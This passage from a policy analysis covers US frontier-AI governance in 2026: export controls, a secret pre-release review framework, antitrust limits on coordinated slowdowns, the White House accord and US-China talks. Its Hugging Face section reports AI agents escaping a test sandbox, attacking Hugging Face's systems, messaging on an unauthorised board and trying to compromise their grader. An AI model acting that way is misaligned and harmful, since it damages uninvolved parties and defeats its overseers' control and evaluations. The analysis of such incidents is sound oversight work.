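Commerce relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for US organisations the government had approved. On 30 June he told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

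By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also stops more harmless coding requests. In addition, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
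- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the department. The official quoted by Axios had expected the government to finish hardening its systems within a few weeks, so the controls might have ended in early July anyway. Anthropic had obeyed the letter while disputing its basis, and it then openly accepted new limits on its own releases. Its announcement lists no promise from the government in return, such as a standard for deciding when to withdraw a model again.

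### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It released the models only to a small group of trusted partners and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

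Some commentators had suspected that the June letter was further punishment for Anthropic's stand against the Department of War. The restriction on OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, suggests that officials were also worried about the models themselves. OpenAI got a request rather than an order, but Anthropic's reported refusal to pause could explain the difference.

The agencies finished the framework by the start of August, and on 4 August the White House briefed selected companies on it and told them it would not publish the text. According to press reports cited in Protect Democracy's brief, the framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but defines neither condition clearly. During a 30-day review, the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment with a log of all access, and its own employees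 could use the model only under restrictions. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review.

The framework reportedly leaves out open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said it was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models, because it depends on voluntary cooperation. Oddly, the exclusion means the framework would call for a review if the developer of Alder, the imaginary American model from earlier, sold access that it could later withdraw, but not if it published Alder's weights, which nobody could recall.

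Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the non-profit in September. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

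- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- The only record cited for the legal authority behind it is a draft of an executive order from May.
- The other 28 records, from 25 June to 17 September, are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a model.

The last group suggests that government approval of a developer's first customers has become routine. OpenAI had said only that it "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it just sent a list. But the index refers to partners "cleared" for access, and the 28 messages run from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview until well after the framework was complete.

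The White House argues that its tests may contain classified information, and a developer that knew them in detail could train a model to pass. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but weaker reasons to hide who must take them and how long the review can last. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long published technical thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the methods of assessment stayed secret. In August an unnamed official defended the decision not to publish by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". By October the government was invoking the exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with that remark.

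### How far this amounts to licensing

In an ordinary licensing system, the law forbids an activity without permission, an agency grants permission by known criteria, and the permission protects its holder. No law forbids an American developer from releasing a frontier system without approval. The Center for American Progress still calls the new arrangement licensing in practice, because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can have it.

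This claim depends mostly on what a developer risks by declining a review. Suppose Alder's developer refuses one and launches. It would break no law and owe no fine, but the Commerce Department could send it a letter that evening. Unless it could check the nationality of every user, it would then lose all its customers for an unknown period. A month's delay is a small loss compared with that risk. De Mooy thinks developers have probably made this comparison.

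The threat rests on one case, and companies have other reasons to cooperate. Just Security suggests that early access arranged with the government could entrench the leading developers. OpenAI submitted its later Astra model for review, and in CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* Altman called the process "productive". His "bad news" in June is better evidence of pressure because it shows what OpenAI would have done without the request. "Licensing" fairly describes how the leading American developers released closed models in the summer of 2026, but it does not describe training, which the government left alone, or open models.

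In some respects a developer is worse off than under a formal licence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. A review also does not protect the developer afterwards. The government took part in the tests of Fable 5 and still had the model withdrawn three days after its release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes the model as "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch", though "cleared" may be too strong, given the official's account of a failed request to pause.

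### The law behind the letter

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also had to treat a reply from a model on an American server as an export, although it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A rule about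 military intelligence in particular countries is also a strange basis for restricting every foreigner.

Still, the order was not plainly unlawful. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority for it plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), his larger criticism is that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

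Anthropic had little opportunity to contest the decision before it took effect. The letter gave no detailed reasons to answer, and the ninety minutes left no time for a hearing. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm that Legion had asked the court to stop. A developer that agrees to a request, as OpenAI did, has even less to appeal against.

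### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The company's legislative proposal, summarised in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The risks it lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of AI research.

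OpenAI published a competing plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day of the executive order. Under the plan, Congress would make CAISI a permanent body and, once it had enough expertise, require the most capable models to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would still decide, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

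| | Practice since June 2026 | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models that officials designate, partly through classified tests | Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | The most capable models, with no figure given |
| Who evaluates | Officials from several agencies | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | CAISI, with periodic assessments by outside bodies |
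| Power to block a release | None under the order; Commerce used export law | Yes | No |
| Procedural limits on the government | No enforceable ones in the order | A statutory process with safeguards against misuse | A statutory deadline; the developer may release if CAISI misses it |
| Consequence for a developer | Possible loss of the whole market | A blocked release, or penalties tied to global revenue | Unspecified penalties for breaking safety, transparency or reporting duties |

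Anthropic's figures would let a developer know in advance whether the law applied to it, which is not possible under the secret framework. But De Mooy warns that further training after the main run can change a model's capabilities without taking it over a FLOP threshold. The company-size test leaves another gap, because if Alder's developer were small and efficient, it could build a model as capable as Fable 5 and have no obligations under the proposal. OpenAI's wording could cover that model, but somebody else would have to decide what "most capable" means.

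OpenAI's plan would place light limits on the developer, which must wait, submit to tests and publish the results, but may then release a model even if CAISI considers it dangerous. It would limit CAISI firmly, because a missed deadline frees the developer. This suits a company that wants to keep control over release, but works badly if the tests reveal a real danger. Anthropic's plan handles that case better, but it requires developers to trust the government with more power, so its value to them depends on how strong the safeguards are. Safeguards can have force when they are written into a statute as conditions. Judge Lin struck down one of the designations against Anthropic partly because the Department of War had ignored conditions set by Congress.

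Neither plan would limit the government much if it left export law as it is. OpenAI's deadline would bind CAISI, but the June letter came from the Secretary of Commerce, who relied on a different statute. The same problem would arise if a court or an agency found a model safe under Anthropic's plan. Under either plan, Alder could pass its evaluation and still be withdrawn the same day under another letter. To limit both sides, Congress would have to make the new process the only way to stop the release of an American model, or apply the same protections to every other way. The Center for American Progress recommends the second option, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever authority the government uses.

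## Developers' plans to slow down together and the White House accord

The government's interventions of June 2026 affected releases and left decisions about training to the developers. A developer worried about the speed of its training can slow down at any time, but it has little reason to do so alone. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

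### Why one developer will not stop alone

As Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, later argued that a pause by one developer alone would change which company leads but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. It said such a pause could even make everyone less safe by letting the least cautious developers catch up. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and it could verify this.

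Suppose Alder's developer has one close rival, and both companies would like six more months for safety work. If the rival waits, Alder's developer can win customers by going ahead. If the rival goes ahead, Alder's developer loses customers by waiting, and nobody is much safer. The rival faces the same choice, so both companies go ahead, although each would have preferred that they both wait.

Anthropic's statement describes a slightly easier situation. Verification would be enough for a developer that prefers waiting together to winning alone, because it only needs to know that the others are waiting. A developer that would cheat given the chance must also expect a penalty. Since outsiders cannot tell which kind of developer a company is, a sensible agreement would include both verification and penalties.

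In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Anthropic's Dario Amodei attributes it to the models of 2023 being too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developer intends. Both explanations may be right. By 2026 models were no longer too weak for this, but developers still could not be confident that others would join a pause.

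### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, and switched off the usual safeguards for the test. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

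The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that the agents expected to find some of the test's answers at Hugging Face. OpenAI afterwards paused work on its next Astra model, as well as reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier systems, investigated the incident and published its findings in August.

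Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei made the incident one of his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he got to that forecast from agents running on a test range without safeguards. The objection is fair about the timing and the amount of damage. But the missing safeguards explain only why the agents were willing to hack, not why they attacked a company unconnected to the test.

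### Amodei's three steps

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. Employees issued a public statement about pacing on 28 July, and on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities until safety work could keep up.

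His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment, but he was not asking anyone to stop training.

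The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
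3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

The first step provides the verification that a limit on the pace of AI development would need, which is why Amodei put it first. The limit itself comes in the second step, which the essay describes less definitely. Holland & Knight describes the possibilities as caps on training compute, rules about the structure of training runs, and restrictions on using AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer took it further.

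Three rival chief executives soon expressed support, but for different things. Sam Altman of OpenAI called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but did not think OpenAI had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a variation on the plan, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Only Altman is known to have added a specific commitment, which was to have embedded evaluators rather than to slow development.

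President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state press was also hostile. The companies would therefore have to coordinate without the government support that Amodei thought they needed.

### What antitrust law makes of an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering their justification.

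Pacing can look much like restricting output. If Alder's developer and its rival agree that neither will start a larger training run before June, their customers will wait longer for a better model than they would under competition. A good motive may not make the agreement lawful. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

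Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. That distinction is reasonable, but no court has drawn it yet, and lawyers have to advise companies before one does. If the lawyers wrongly expect leniency, the companies face years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general.

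The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the slowdown. Felstead analyses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
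- If the developers sign a pact, a court may well treat it as illegal per se.
- If each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. Even so, one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

To work, a pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these to prove that the developers had an agreement. Embedded evaluators mostly avoid this problem because each developer can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals.

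Existing antitrust safe harbours are too narrow. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and a venture that notifies the government risks only actual damages. The act would suit several of the activities that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses, such as joint safety testing and pooling resources. But its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the parties' other research, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight therefore calls the protection partial.

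Federal agencies also issued a statement in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. The statement covers technical information such as attack signatures, so it would help OpenAI warn Anthropic about a new jailbreak, but not help the two companies agree on a date for the next training run. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew more general guidance on collaboration between competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* noted in the summer of 2026 that the agencies had consulted on a replacement but had not issued one.

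### The consumers' lawsuit and the case for an exemption

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that it cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

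The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew the law was a problem, and that carrying on without one is evidence of intent.

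The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Companies may lawfully do the same thing for separate reasons, so a complaint has to contain facts that suggest they agreed to do it. The statement "We agree that AI should slow down" includes no date, quantity or price, and a company that refuses to wait for a waiver may be acting alone. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but by his account the talks were about safety.

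The developers' later conduct does not look much like a cartel's either. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing theirs. This helps the defendants in court, but also suggests that the September statements did little to slow releases.

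Amodei's request for a waiver got little support from current and former antitrust officials. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. His predecessor, Lina Khan, considered existing law sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests a possible way forward through new guidance and the department's existing "business review", in which officials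 tell a company in advance whether they would object to its plan.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the specialists who responded also opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption. Other lawmakers have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

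The two sides are partly discussing different things. Kanter is surely right that developers can warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. But Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development, which Amodei wants to limit. Guidance also binds only the agencies that issue it, so it would not have stopped the four consumers from suing.

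Informal help from officials has the same weakness. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. Felstead would prefer a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at defined thresholds. Obeying the statute would not be a conspiracy, so the companies would not need an agreement or an exemption.

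### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump brought industry leaders to the White House, where he and six executives signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. ("Super intelligence" has been the government's official term for AI since that month.) The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

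Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company undertakes to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models in training and in use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that the models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
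3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer seems to be a response to the Hugging Face incident. None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. A company could double its training compute every month and still comply with the accord, as long as it monitored the results. Amodei had proposed both outside scrutiny and a limit on speed, but the White House adopted only the scrutiny.

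Even the third layer is weaker than what Amodei had asked for, because an auditor who visited once a year would satisfy it, whereas an embedded evaluator stays at the company. NDTV Profit (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. A company that falsely told its customers it had an outside auditor might face a claim for deception, but that would punish the false statement, not the failure to have an audit.

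Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but a constitution normally limits the government that adopts it. The accord is a political commitment, and the limits that Republic World quotes all fall on the companies, although the president signed it. They do not cover when the Commerce Department may withdraw a model, as it did in June, the secret rules for reviewing releases, or the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War over military uses.

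Those present disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name its members or explain its powers.

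### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. *An update on independent evaluators* lets Anthropic require narrow redactions to their reports but not veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

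Both companies have therefore done roughly what they promised in September. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the promise has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the evaluators do not get everything an employee would. He accepts that the companies have intellectual property to protect. Some redaction is also unavoidable, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would defeat its purpose.

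When the limit is on speed, delaying an evaluator's report could matter more than redacting it. Suppose Alder's developer promises not to use a new model in its research for two weeks and breaks the promise on the third day. If the report comes out a month later, the public learns of the breach after the developer has gained what it wanted. A fair arrangement would let the evaluator report the breach at once and add the details later.

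On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives details of both.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before a release and when a developer starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
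| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government body or an approved third party; power to block release, training or internal use | Gives agencies early access to some models, as it promised in June |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors | Has given six METR staff such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve the next one; an agency could extend it | A trial wait of 14 days |
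| Pacing | Safety standards that rise with capability; power to halt training or deployment until the developer meets them | Has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks |

Anthropic's legislative proposal in June concerned blocking releases. The November principles would also let officials stop a developer from training a model or using it internally. Of the six decisions that make up control over a frontier system, the decision to train had been the one in which others had the least say, and in these principles a developer is offering to share it.

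The speed limit restricts a use of AI that nobody outside the company can see. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. When Anthropic finishes training a better Claude, the obvious next step is to use it to develop its successor. Under the 14-day rule, researchers on future models must keep using the older model while others study the new one. Safety and security work is exempt. The exemption is sensible, but it would be hard to police without someone on site, since the same model can repair security flaws and speed up training runs.

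Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research runs continue, and the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and related work. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic is also holding back new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse.

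This is evidence against the idea that a developer will never slow down alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic adopted a waiting period less than a quarter as long as the shortest one it wants Congress to impose on everybody. That is about what one would expect from a company that can tolerate losing weeks to its rivals but not months. Anthropic also decides when the delay ends, and it would face no penalty for ending it early.

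### Regulatory capture and self-policing

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks made this charge on the Friday after the September essay. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him telling the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The article adds that an audit costs about the same whatever a company's size, so a large developer can absorb the cost easily and a start-up cannot. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

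Amodei's own essay partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every developer slows by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead, and Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that this company is Anthropic.

Part of the accusation now looks weaker. Townhall complained that the September essay left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic money when its products cause harm. The November essay supports existing liability, says that compliance with AI regulation should not shield a company from it, and would leave states free to pass stricter laws. A company trying to capture its regulator would more naturally ask for one weak federal rule and protection from everything else. The principles also apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. But they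 would still burden any challenger that caught up, so the worry about competition remains. Anthropic also risks little by praising strict laws that may never pass. The delayed training run is better evidence of sincerity, because the delay hurts the company now.

The evaluators' independence is also disputed. Sacks said that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative alleges that Open Philanthropy, a foundation, partly funds METR, and points out that the foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies. These ties do not show that METR has softened a finding, but a developer that picks its own inspector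 invites that suspicion. The simplest solution is for a public body to appoint or approve the evaluators, which Dario Amodei's second principle would require for audits.

Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei largely concedes the point in his November essay, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Anthropic's motives, but Sacks welcomed the accord, which leaves the policing to the companies.

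Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thought that Amodei said a great deal about controlling AI but ignored who would control the regulators with the power to shut it down. Anthropic has more reason than most to take this seriously, because it lost access to its own customers in June at ninety minutes' notice. The November principles say that officials should act under a clear procedure. But they would give those officials power over training and internal use as well as release, so the procedure would have to be considerably stronger than anything the government has offered so far.

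### The prospects for a law

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September for a cabinet-level agency to police AI, while Trump has continued to argue for light regulation. Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws or, as Amodei wants, set a minimum that states can exceed.

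The four layers of the accord look like the easiest part to enact because Trump and six companies have signed them and the text allows for later legislation. The accord doesn't specify who approves the auditors, what they test or the penalty for a company that obstructs them, but a statute could quickly do so.

A speed limit will probably be much harder to pass, because Trump has rejected a slowdown and a 60-day wait would cost developers far more than an audit. But it is the part that most needs a law. The companies cannot safely agree on a wait among themselves, and the evidence so far suggests that a company acting alone will adopt only a short one.

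## What the United States and China have agreed about each other's AI

The last step of Amodei's plan was an agreement with authoritarian governments, which for frontier systems mostly means China. American and Chinese leaders have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023 and have reached several understandings about how a state uses AI in war and how one government might warn the other about an accident. None of these limits what either country may develop. Meanwhile, each government has used export law to restrict what the other can obtain, without asking for its consent.

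### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023, and authorised talks between officials. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The delegations were also poorly matched. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

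Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they saw losing control of AI as a rather abstract danger, because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical applications. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested in the most advanced AI or so unaware of its risks. If he is right, the Chinese delegates may have played down the danger as a bargaining tactic.

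Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024, and both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander call this two parallel declarations. Each government had its own reasons for the policy and neither made its restraint depend on the other's, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The Lima statement is a political commitment that comes close to mutual recognition, because both leaders publicly accepted the same limit.

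The agreement's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. It would still allow an AI system to sift early-warning data or rank targets for a president. The declaration also gives neither side a way to inspect the other's command system.

### Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but by his account it had little interest until the spring of 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their systems. Amodei refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank.

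China's first official response was sceptical. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this scepticism gave way to a worry that American companies could keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecommunications and logistics networks remained open to attack.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI, so the evidence of an understanding comes from officials' later statements. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". That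 commits the governments to meet, but not to adopt the kind of rules a protocol suggests.

### Washington, September 2026

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. According to the Taiwanese United Daily News, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Xi then made a state visit from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results afterwards. The table compares the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

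| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed; "AI" throughout |

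The two lists match in substance. The difference in the last row is minor, but it shows that one government may announce an agreement that the other leaves out.

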